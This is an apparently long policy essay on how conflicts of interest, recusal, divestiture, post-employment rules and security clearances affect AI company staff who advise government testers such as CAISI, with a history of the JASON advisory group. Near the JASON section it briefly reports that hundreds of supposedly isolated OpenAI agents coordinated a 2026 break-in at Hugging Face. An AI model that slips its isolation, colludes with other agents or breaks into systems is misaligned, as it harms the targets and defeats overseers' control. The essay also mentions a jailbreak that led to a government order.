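Anthropic's staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the day the company listed, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. An Anthropic engineer with a $1 million stake who moved to CAISI that week could therefore have sold only $100,000 of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the company's filing lists later dates for selling other restricted shares. Until the engineer could sell the rest, they would have to stay out of anything that affected Anthropic, unless the company and its banks agreed to an early sale.

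OpenAI is an even harder case. In June it filed confidential paperwork for a listing (The Next Web, 2026), but it said that "it may be a while", partly because some of its plans would be easier as a private company (Fox Business, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). An OpenAI engineer who joins the regulator can't use the small-holdings exemption and may have no buyer for their shares. Recusal could therefore last until OpenAI arranges a sale, which gives the company some control over when the engineer can start work on its models for the regulator.

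Selling a company's shares may not end the engineer's interest in it either. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, according to Dina. A former Anthropic engineer who put the proceeds into shares of Alphabet, Google's parent, would still have a small indirect stake in Anthropic and a larger stake in Google, its competitor.

Government employees who are forced to sell assets can defer the capital gains tax if they get a certificate of divestiture before selling and move the proceeds into Treasury bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. If half of the engineer's $1 million were taxable gain, the engineer could defer $119,000 in federal tax at the top rate of 23.8%. Special government employees can't get a certificate. The deferral also doesn't help with the unvested shares, which are the larger loss.

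Sellers also give up any later rise in the price. Anthropic's private valuation was $965 billion in early June, and on its first day of trading it was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Ignoring dilution, somebody who sold at the June valuation to take a government job missed the chance to double their money. Selling can also avoid a loss. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so a stake worth $1 million at the opening price lost about $208,000 in two days.

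Once the engineer has sold the shares, section 208 no longer applies to them, but a separate ethics rule covers former employers. For one year after leaving an employer, federal employees should stay out of matters in which that employer is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can authorise them to take part if its need for them outweighs that concern. President Biden required his appointees to sign a pledge that extended the period to two years, but President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

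| Task at CAISI | While the engineer still owns the shares | First year, after selling | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the former employer's new model | No | Only with authorisation | Yes |
| Help write a testing standard for all frontier developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test a competitor's model | Depends on how directly the result affects the former employer | Yes | Yes |
| Build general testing tools and train colleagues | Usually | Yes | Yes |

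The agency benefits a lot when an engineer sells their shares. An engineer who keeps them can do little beyond general research and training, while one who sells can do nearly everything except test their old employer's models. But those are the models the engineer knows best, and much of that knowledge will be out of date when the one-year restriction ends.

A company could try to solve the engineer's problem by letting the remaining shares vest early, but this would give a future regulator $1 million that the company did not owe. US ethics rules seem right to call for a two-year recusal when an employer that knows about the government job makes a payment of more than $10,000 outside its normal practice. It would be safer for developers to adopt a standing policy of partial vesting for anyone who leaves for public service, whichever agency they join and whatever they have said about the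 company.

The engineer could instead go on unpaid leave and let the shares keep vesting, as managers in the Tech Force may, but this would not remove the conflict under section 208. The engineer would still have an interest in the unvested shares and would probably still count as the company's employee, in which case all the company's financial interests would be treated as the engineer's own.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that selling shares is unappealing to people who would serve only briefly. Few engineers would sell $1 million of stock for three weeks of emergency work. Recusal and narrow tasks are more realistic for short appointments.

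### What a waiver should justify

Section 208 allows two kinds of individual waiver. For most employees, the official who appointed them must find in advance that their financial interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the integrity of their work. For special government employees on advisory committees, the appointing official may instead certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. An agency can therefore let an expert with a large stake sit on a committee if it needs their services enough, but should find it harder to give the same person a policy job. Agencies must release waivers on request, though they can withhold some details.

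David Sacks's waivers as the White House's AI and crypto czar had to meet the stricter test because he did not serve on an advisory committee. The first, from March 2025, covered digital assets and said he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of them, including at least $85 million of his own. A second covered AI. In November 2025, the New York Times reported that he still had at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, and that the public documents did not give the value of his remaining holdings. A spokesperson for Sacks said he had followed the rules and denied that he had a conflict of interest.

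Many of the 449 companies sell ordinary software with some AI in it, so the count overstates his stake in frontier models. He had also given up a lot. But outsiders can't judge whether an interest is "substantial" without knowing its value.

Under government ethics regulations, agencies deciding whether to grant a waiver should consider both the dollar value of an interest and its size relative to the person's wealth. Considering relative size favours the rich. A $10 million stake is 1% of a billionaire's wealth, while the engineer's $1 million might be 80% of theirs, so the billionaire could get a waiver with ten times as much at stake. This is partly reasonable, because $10 million may affect a billionaire's judgement less than $1 million affects an engineer's. But the regulations also list the importance of the person's role, the sensitivity of the matter, and whether the agency could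 change the person's duties. These factors weigh heavily against a waiver for someone who designs national AI policy, since almost any decision that helps the industry would help his portfolio.

A convincing waiver for Sacks would have given the approximate value of the investments he kept and a deadline for selling those he could. It would also have explained why he needed to work on matters affecting those companies rather than advise on other parts of AI policy. The government might reply that investors with his experience won't serve on such terms. That wouldn't justify describing a large financial interest as small, but it would be a reason for Congress to consider allowing waivers for senior policy jobs when the government needs the person's services, in exchange for more public disclosure.

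The UK dealt with a similar conflict by agreement. In June 2023 it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, to chair the taskforce that later became AISI. The conditions reportedly included giving up his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models (the large general-purpose models the taskforce was meant to study) and managing conflicts from his other investments. The strictest condition therefore applied to the shares that posed the greatest conflict, and Hogarth could keep his career in venture capital. The weakness of this arrangement is enforcement, because Hogarth would mainly have risked losing his appointment by breaking it, whereas an American official who breaks section 208 commits a crime.

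### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the least disruptive of these rules because advisers can keep their shares and continue advising the government. But it may make their advice more biased. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) found this effect in an experiment in which students guessed the value of coins in jars. The students saw each jar briefly from a distance and received suggestions from advisers who could examine the jars more closely.

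Some advisers earned more when the student's guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and only some of their students knew this. The averages were:

| Adviser's incentive | Adviser's suggestion | Student's guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

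Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by $2.67 more on average. But disclosure led the advisers to raise their suggestions by $4.00, so the students guessed higher and earned less than if they had been told nothing.

The advisers may have expected the students to discount their advice and exaggerated to make up for it, much as the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model would. Or they may have felt freer to exaggerate once the students had been warned. In that model, though, an official who knows the exact bias can't be fooled on average. The students could be fooled because they knew which way the advisers were biased but not by how much. Officials who read an adviser's financial disclosure are in much the same position.

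Later experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on what else advisers and the people they advise can do. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could punish advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one, and gave better advice.

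Governments can use both findings. An official, unlike the students, can stop consulting an adviser who turns out to have exaggerated. Officials can also check some claims against other sources. A disclosure rule may also persuade some experts to sell their shares before applying. But most of the engineers a testing agency hires would probably file confidential financial reports, which ethics lawyers see but the public doesn't. The engineers' colleagues need to know at least which companies the engineers have a stake in. They also need to act on that information, because disclosure could otherwise do more harm than good.

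### Waiting before joining the government

Some people would go further and make company staff wait a year or two before advising a government at all. This would weaken old loyalties, but their knowledge would also become outdated. Under the assumptions used earlier for former staff, the squared error of an unbiased engineer's advice reaches about 0.031 after two years, twice that of a mildly biased current employee. The engineer would also still have a financial interest in the company through any shares they kept.

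Agencies would do better to let people hired from AI companies start at once, have them sell their shares as soon as they can, and keep them out of decisions about their former employer for a year. The agency should authorise them in writing to answer colleagues' factual questions during that year, subject to any confidentiality agreement. A former OpenAI engineer could then tell CAISI's testers which tests of GPT 5.6 were likely to mislead, while somebody else judged the results. A longer recusal is defensible for people who can't sell their shares or who received a special payment for leaving.

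### Leaving for a company

Exit rules address the risk that officials will favour a future employer or take confidential information to it. Section 208 covers part of this risk by barring officials from matters affecting any company with which they are negotiating about a job. This could quickly become unworkable in AI, because a tester who interviewed with three frontier developers would have to drop most of their work, and their manager would probably guess why.

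The rule may also start too late. The patent examiners in Tabakovic and Wollmann's study were lenient towards firms that might hire them, including firms that never did. A recusal rule cannot cover every company an official might want to work for.

After people leave, section 207 of the same code restricts whom they can lobby:

- They may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially.
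- For two years, the same applies to specific matters that were under their official responsibility in their last year.
- Senior officials also may not try to influence their old agency on anyone else's behalf for a year, and the most senior face a broader two-year ban.

These rules don't stop anybody taking a job, so a CAISI tester could go straight to work for an AI developer. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, was to return to the software company Palantir in 2026, according to *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026). Somebody that senior would normally be barred from lobbying his old office for a year, but could help Palantir colleagues prepare their case to that office.

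The UK regulates the jobs people take after leaving government. Until October 2025 an advisory committee, ACOBA, reviewed the jobs that former ministers and the most senior officials wanted to take. The government abolished it after years of complaints that it had no power to punish anyone. The prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now deals with former ministers, the Civil Service Commission deals with the most senior officials, and departments handle everybody else. The most senior people need approval for two years after leaving, and others covered by the rules usually need it for one. Approval can come with a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Ministers who seriously break the rules are now expected to repay their severance, but breaking them is still not a crime.

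Most AISI testers are too junior to need approval automatically when they take a new job. They may still need it if they have dealt with the new employer officially or seen its competitors' sensitive information. Anyone who has tested several developers' unreleased models has probably done both.

### How many officials go to AI companies

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 senior Biden administration officials who have since gone to AI companies. The project, a watchdog group, argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) that such hiring helps the industry get lax rules and lucrative contracts. By contrast, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) followed 27 former chief AI officers, who had overseen federal agencies' use of AI, and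 found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had.

The difference may come mainly from how each chose its cases. The Revolving Door Project searched for former officials who were already at AI companies, so its tracker can't show what share of departing officials made the move. If 1,000 senior officials left the administration, 100 would be 10% of them, but if 4,000 left, it would be 2.5%. The project also counted chip makers, investment firms and consultancies with AI clients as AI companies, and many of the officials it listed may never have dealt with AI in government. The tracker does show that the industry has hired plenty of people who might serve in a future Democratic administration.

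Brookings started with people who had held a particular job, which is a better way to find out what usually happens afterwards. But its sample of 27 is small, and chief AI officers mostly manage their own agency's use of AI. Companies have less reason to court them because they don't decide whether a developer may release a model. A return to an old career in industry can also count as reinforcing that career, even though it might be the conflict a regulator worries about. Neither count shows whether anyone changed a decision to get a job.

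### How long the exit limits should be

A two-year ban on testers working for any frontier developer would be hard to justify. It would shut them out of most of the field while their skills went out of date, and few good engineers would take the job on those terms. The Institute for Law & AI worries that even existing limits could interfere with people's work long after a short period of service. Testers also pose less risk than officials who decide on releases, if the comparison with SEC lawyers and patent examiners holds.

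The better reason to restrict testers is that they know several companies' secrets. A six-month wait before they work on a competing model would be reasonable, since Google DeepMind embargoes some of its sensitive papers for that long. Officials who decide whether companies may release their models should wait a year before working for any developer they have ruled on. Both groups should be banned for a year from lobbying their old agency and from helping others prepare to lobby it. US law now mostly allows such help.

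The government should pay people while it keeps them out of work, as DeepMind does. If five testers earning $160,000 a year left CAISI in the same year, paying each for six months would cost $400,000, or 4% of the centre's $10 million budget. That is a lot for a small agency, but losing recruits who would refuse an unpaid ban could easily cost it more. People who served for only a few weeks should face limits only on the specific matters they worked on.

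## Security clearance and classified advice

An engineer who has sold all their shares may still be unable to help the government with its most sensitive questions about AI, because some of the evidence is classified and only people with a security clearance can see it.

A clearance is a government's decision to trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. The main US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Secret information could seriously damage national security if it were disclosed, and Top Secret information could do exceptionally grave damage. Some intelligence is also held in compartments that require separate approval. Even people with the right clearance are allowed to see only what they need for their work.

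After an applicant submits the paperwork, investigators interview the applicant's family, friends, neighbours and colleagues. An official then decides whether anything they found, such as drug use or foreign contacts, makes the person too risky to clear. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with compartmented access usually takes six months to more than a year.

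Under the assumptions used earlier, a former employee's advantage over a current one lasts only about a year. An engineer who resigned from OpenAI and then waited a year for a clearance would lose that advantage before reading any classified material. Agencies should start the clearance process while the engineer still works at the company.

An employee who changes agencies can also wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept a clearance they already hold. Contractors who have had no access to classified information for over two years need a new clearance, though it may come faster than the first.

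### Who can't get a clearance

Non-citizens can't get a security clearance, although agencies can sometimes give them limited access to classified information by other means. The institute describes immigrants as a large share of the top AI talent in the United States but doesn't give a figure. That share would overstate the problem, because immigrants who become citizens are eligible. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, of whom 40 are foreign nationals. If a quarter of the other 60 fail the vetting or decline it, the government can clear 45.

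Past drug use is probably the main obstacle to a clearance for citizens in Silicon Valley. Most states now allow some marijuana use. But experts told the institute that some federal agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others ignore use from several years ago. Applicants can't easily predict which standard they will face, and some good candidates presumably never apply.

Citizenship can also limit who works with an unclassified model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including the company's foreign employees in the United States, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Schiff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Until Commerce lifted it at the end of June, the order barred some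 of Anthropic's staff from models they may have helped build.

### Getting people cleared sooner

An interim clearance lets someone start work after an initial review, while the full investigation continues. It can save several months, but some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that they can do little useful work.

The government would do better to clear people before it needs them, as the institute proposes for its reserve corps. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost just over $1 million, or about a tenth of CAISI's annual budget. Many of them might never serve, but the expense is small for avoiding a six-month wait in an emergency.

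A security clearance does not remove a conflict of interest. A cleared OpenAI engineer would still have money at stake in a decision about GPT 5.6, and fewer people could check the engineer's advice if it were classified.

### What each side can't see

Suppose a company's testers find that a new model can take over a certain kind of water pump controller in three attempts out of ten. Without access to classified intelligence, they might consider this a moderate risk. A cleared official might know that a hostile government is already inside several water utilities' networks and lacks only this step, which would make the result alarming. But the official may not be able to tell whether three in ten is the model's real limit or the result of a badly designed test.

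Some people can do both, such as the cleared academics in JASON and company staff who work on classified contracts. There are probably too few of them, and the government has recently lost some of its own expertise. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration.

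The June order against Anthropic shows what can happen when the two sides don't share what they know. Commerce cited an undisclosed national security concern. Officials later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore some of its safeguards. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently tipped off the department. If Commerce had let Anthropic's engineers and CAISI's testers examine the finding first, it might have found a narrower response than shutting down two models.

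### Executive Order 14409

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an order that moved part of the government's model testing into classified channels. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up the following process:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
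2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. An earlier draft had a 90-day review. According to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March, helped persuade Trump to delay the order and dropped his opposition once the review was cut to 30 days.

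The order gives CAISI no role by name. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is one of several bodies that the three lead agencies must consult. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention the public.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

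The administration could stop the reports easily because nothing required them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their models but did not provide for public results.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". A saved copy of his press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), shows that it at first described a bipartisan coalition of senators, but the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) has only his signature. He supported the NSA's role and argued that public reports help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

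The halt was only partial. On 17 July, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, that included a chart comparing the best American and Chinese models (NIST, 2026). Later that month, it published a joint report with its British counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). The centre has also issued guidance on handling incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. ABC News therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

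Every model assessment on NIST's list since June is of a Chinese model, but so were the two from the previous 12 months, both of DeepSeek models. Judging by this list, CAISI was publishing little about individual American models even before the reported instruction, and it is hard to tell how many reports the public has missed.

The security explanation doesn't fit one change well. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results as appropriate. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that the latest reports reportedly left these findings out (Khanna (2026)). Publishing them would give hackers little help. CAISI may have lacked the staff or time to include them, but the administration should explain the omission.

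### A framework that only some companies have read

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final but did not release the document, the tests or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, which agreed to the framework.

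Smaller developers were unhappy. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, and some of their developers fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. But the exclusion also spares these developers a review, which could help them catch up. The source also said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", so even a company that had read it might not know whether its next model was covered.

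The framework may also widen the gap between company staff and officials. Companies would reportedly keep a model in a high-security environment during the 30 days and limit employees' access to it. This protects the model from theft, but it could shut out the engineers who understand the model best just when officials have questions.

Outsiders have had little success in getting the document. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued several agencies for it, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release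 Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### How much needs to be secret

Governments have good reasons to classify some of this work. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. Developers could train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores meaningless. Publishing intelligence about an enemy's plans can expose the person or device that collected it. Companies may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep its details private.

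But these reasons apply to some kinds of information much more than others:

| Information | Would publishing it help an attacker? | Another reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence about planned attacks | Yes, a lot | Protects sources |
| Software flaws a model has found | Yes, until someone fixes them | None |
| Test questions and answers | Sometimes | Developers could train on them |
| A model's overall score | A little | Could hurt sales before release |
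| The threshold for a covered model | A little | Developers could aim just below it |
| Which companies take part | Hardly | Companies may prefer privacy |
| How the government picks trusted partners | Hardly | None that is obvious |

The United States has kept even the last two rows largely private. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all models but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Britain's AISI is more open. It has published how well two Chinese open-weight models did on hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and in simulated attacks on whole networks (UK AISI), and, in April, results for OpenAI's GPT 5.5. A government can evidently describe a model's hacking skills in public while withholding the more dangerous details.

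Too much secrecy makes bad advice harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. If the test is faulty, a university researcher who could spot the fault will probably never see the test. An adviser who has seen classified results can also win an argument by saying that the secret evidence supports them. Classification therefore leaves officials with more advice they can't check, like the advice in Crawford and Sobel's model.

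The companies know much more than the public, because they run their own tests and the government may show them its results. A developer that dislikes a decision can therefore challenge it in detail, while a critic who thinks the decision too lenient has no test results to cite. On 4 August, a group of Democratic senators made a related point about the order against Anthropic, writing that even justified interventions can do harm if the standards behind them are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" (Office of Senator Warner (2026)).

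### Who gains from openness

Many of the organisations in this debate have something to gain. A classified process gives the NSA more power, and smaller developers want to know the rules their larger competitors have seen. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the week before the news of the halt. It may believe that CAISI does good work, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer a tester that publishes, since a favourable public report is good advertising. Anthropic got some of that benefit when it publicised CAISI's praise for its safeguards.

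Former officials who work for developers need the same scrutiny. Dean Ball, for example, joined OpenAI after helping to write the AI Action Plan. If he advised the government on who should test models, he would know the subject unusually well, but his employer would have a stake in the answer.

Clearances can add to these former officials' influence. If a developer has classified contracts, a former official it hires may be able to keep an active clearance. The developer then has someone who can discuss secret test results with the government, while a professor with no stake in the company may have to wait a year for permission to read them.

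## JASON and federally funded research centres

Security clearances take a long time, so a government can clear some professors before it needs their advice. The United States has had a group of cleared academics, called JASON, since about 1960. It also pays for 41 federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which outside organisations run for government agencies under strict conflict-of-interest rules. Both can give officials advice from experts who don't work for AI companies, but those experts may not know what the companies are doing.

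### How JASON works

JASON began when a group of physicists won Pentagon funding to spend a summer learning about defence problems, according to WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. By 2019 it had about 60 members, most of them academics. The members choose who joins. In 2002 they required candidates to have a significant research record and a tenured post at a research university, and to commit to a long session each summer, according to a press report copied by Information Security News.

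Government agencies bring technical problems to JASON and pay for the answers. Members work on the problems together for several weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. In 2002 they had about 15 studies and an annual budget of about $3.5 million, or roughly $230,000 per study.

MITRE, a nonprofit that also runs several federally funded research centres, manages JASON's contract. According to an official cited in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019), the Defense Department signed a five-year umbrella contract under which any agency could order a study. JASON's customers have included the CIA, the Census Bureau and the Department of Health and Human Services.

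JASON decides who works on a study and what they conclude, while the sponsor decides what to ask and often who may read the report. Most of the group's reports are classified or otherwise restricted, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Sponsors can also stop paying, as the Pentagon has done twice.

### How JASON survived two cancelled contracts

In late 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), JASON's main sponsor for four decades, told the group to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused because it decided that they did not meet its standards. DARPA then cancelled JASON's $1.5 million contract and complained that the group was too focused on physics, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). One member called the complaint "nonsense" and said the group had added biologists, chemists,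 computer scientists and engineers.

Several members suspected that DARPA wanted some control over their agenda. Congressman Rush Holt defended the group in a letter reproduced by the American Institute of Physics, arguing that JASON was autonomous because it chose its own members. In May 2002, another Pentagon office gave the group a new contract worth $3.3 million, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002).

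JASON was probably right to refuse, because a sponsor that can appoint three members can later appoint more. But in a field like AI, requiring members to be tenured professors excludes company employees' up-to-date knowledge along with their conflicts of interest. JASON may have relaxed the rule since then, as WAMC mentions members in private industry.

The Pentagon threatened the whole group again in March 2019. Days before the umbrella contract expired, it cancelled the competition for a new one and offered to pay for a single study instead. That would have left other agencies with no way to order studies, and JASON expected to run out of money by the end of April. The Pentagon said it was moving to one-off contracts open to other bidders, according to Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019). Aftergood told NPR that JASON offered "the opposite of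 cheerleading" and that the Pentagon may no longer have wanted to pay for it, which is plausible, though he was guessing at the motive.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, temporarily took over the contract. In December 2019 Congress directed the Defense Department to make a new arrangement with JASON, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The department still requested no money for the group in its next budget, so the House of Representatives added $3 million.

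JASON survived both disputes because it had other customers and supporters in Congress. A new AI panel with one sponsor would have neither. After the second dispute, JASON also depended for a while on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency whose work it reviews.

### The 2017 report on AI

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON to explain recent advances in AI and what they meant for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group took to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. JASON responded with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

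In the best-known passage of its AI report, JASON wrote that most computer scientists found claims of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed". It saw a revolution in AI but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and recommended that the Pentagon spend only modestly on AGI research.

All the briefings were unclassified. An official in the sponsor's office arranged for 17 people to speak to JASON over three days in June and July 2016:

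| Employer | Briefers |
|---|---|
| Universities (9) | Tom Dietterich (Oregon State), Subbarao Kambhampati (Arizona State), Kenneth Forbus (Northwestern), Nicholas Roy (MIT), John Laird and Honglak Lee (Michigan), Jitendra Malik and Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Martial Hebert (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Government (7) | Stephen Welby and David Han (the sponsor's office), John Launchbury (DARPA), Lynne Parker (National Science Foundation), Brian Sadler (Army Research Laboratory), Marc Steinberg (Office of Naval Research), Steven Rogers (Air Force Research Laboratory) |
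| Companies (1) | Peter Norvig (Google) |

The list includes nobody from OpenAI or DeepMind, although both had set out to build AGI. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players that March.

Some of JASON's technical judgements have held up much better than others:

| What JASON wrote | What followed |
|---|---|
| Increasingly, only large organisations with plenty of data and computing power can do cutting-edge research | Right. Companies now produce nearly all notable models |
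| Deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) is weak on reliability, verification and resistance to attack | Right. People can still trick the newest models into ignoring their safeguards |
| With enough data, deep learning might one day plausibly discuss what a person in a picture will do next | Right. General-purpose models now do this |
| The technologies behind the AI boom "may impact AGI only modestly" | Wrong. The most general models today are deep neural networks |
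| Deep learning depends on large sets of labelled data, apart from special cases | True at the time, but soon out of date. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text |
| Policy now limits self-driving vehicles more than technology does | Too optimistic. Companies needed years more engineering to run driverless taxis in a few cities |

JASON contradicted itself on the last point. In a later chapter, it expected self-driving military vehicles to take at least a decade of hard work, partly because civilian ones were only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions.

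The remark about existential threats was a claim about what computer scientists thought, and JASON supported it with another expert panel's conclusions rather than a survey. It may have been accurate, since even in 2024 few of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named this as their main worry. But "uninformed" no longer fairly describes the people who worry about existential risk, since they include Anthropic's Evan Hubinger.

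Recent events have also made loss of control look less far-fetched. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) recounts how hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. This was the sort of behaviour that JASON's sponsor had asked about, though it doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction. To its credit, JASON had answered that methods for checking whether AI systems would behave as intended were immature.

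More company briefers might not have changed the report, because few people in 2016 expected language models to improve as fast as they did. JASON also heard from Stuart Russell, who was already warning in public about AI that pursues the wrong goals, so it must have been aware of that argument. Still, researchers at OpenAI or DeepMind could have explained why they thought AGI was worth attempting and what they planned to try next.

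The members' security clearances did not help with this, because the most useful secrets belonged to companies. Three days of briefings also could not give them the kind of understanding that Collins gained from years among physicists. Any report on AI written then would soon have been out of date. Five months after JASON's report came out, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

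### The 2026 study of plutonium

JASON had much better access to the relevant knowledge when it studied plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) wants to build factories for new pits at a likely cost of more than $30 billion, partly because the old ones may be deteriorating. In 2006 JASON found that most types of pit should last at least 100 years (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*). Congress asked for another assessment in 2019, but the request was too broad for one summer (NNSA, 2020), so JASON instead wrote a two-page letter urging the agency to restart production "expeditiously". Congress later ordered a full study, which JASON finished in March 2026.

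The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the new factories, asked for the unclassified summary. In July it received a copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) with a readable cover and two blacked-out pages. The NNSA cited an exemption that protects agencies' internal deliberations. In *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the group asked whether the agency was suppressing science that didn't support its programme.

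The NNSA had some basis for withholding the summary, because unclassified documents are not automatically cleared for public release and the cover restricted this one to the agency and its contractors. But it released the summary in full on 7 August, about three weeks later, which suggests that little in it needed protecting. The agency is still withholding the main report.

In the summary, JASON says that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) says that the findings cast doubt on the need to replace old pits urgently. *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026) reports that the NNSA interprets the findings differently.

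The summary supports the critics less than they suggest. It covers present performance and gives no estimate of how long the pits will last. JASON expects updated assessments by 2030 and recommends setting up production capabilities that "may be needed" if ageing causes problems later. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) quotes this recommendation but calls it "hardly a ringing endorsement", which seems fair. The summary weakens the argument that ageing makes it urgent to replace the pits, but it doesn't show that the factories are unnecessary.

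JASON gave its sponsor an unwelcome finding, which is good evidence that it was independent. It was presumably also well informed, because the NNSA's laboratories had done the experiments and could show the results to members with security clearances. Those laboratories depend on NNSA money, so JASON's evidence was less independent than its members. Plutonium changes slowly enough that the 2006 study was still useful 20 years later.

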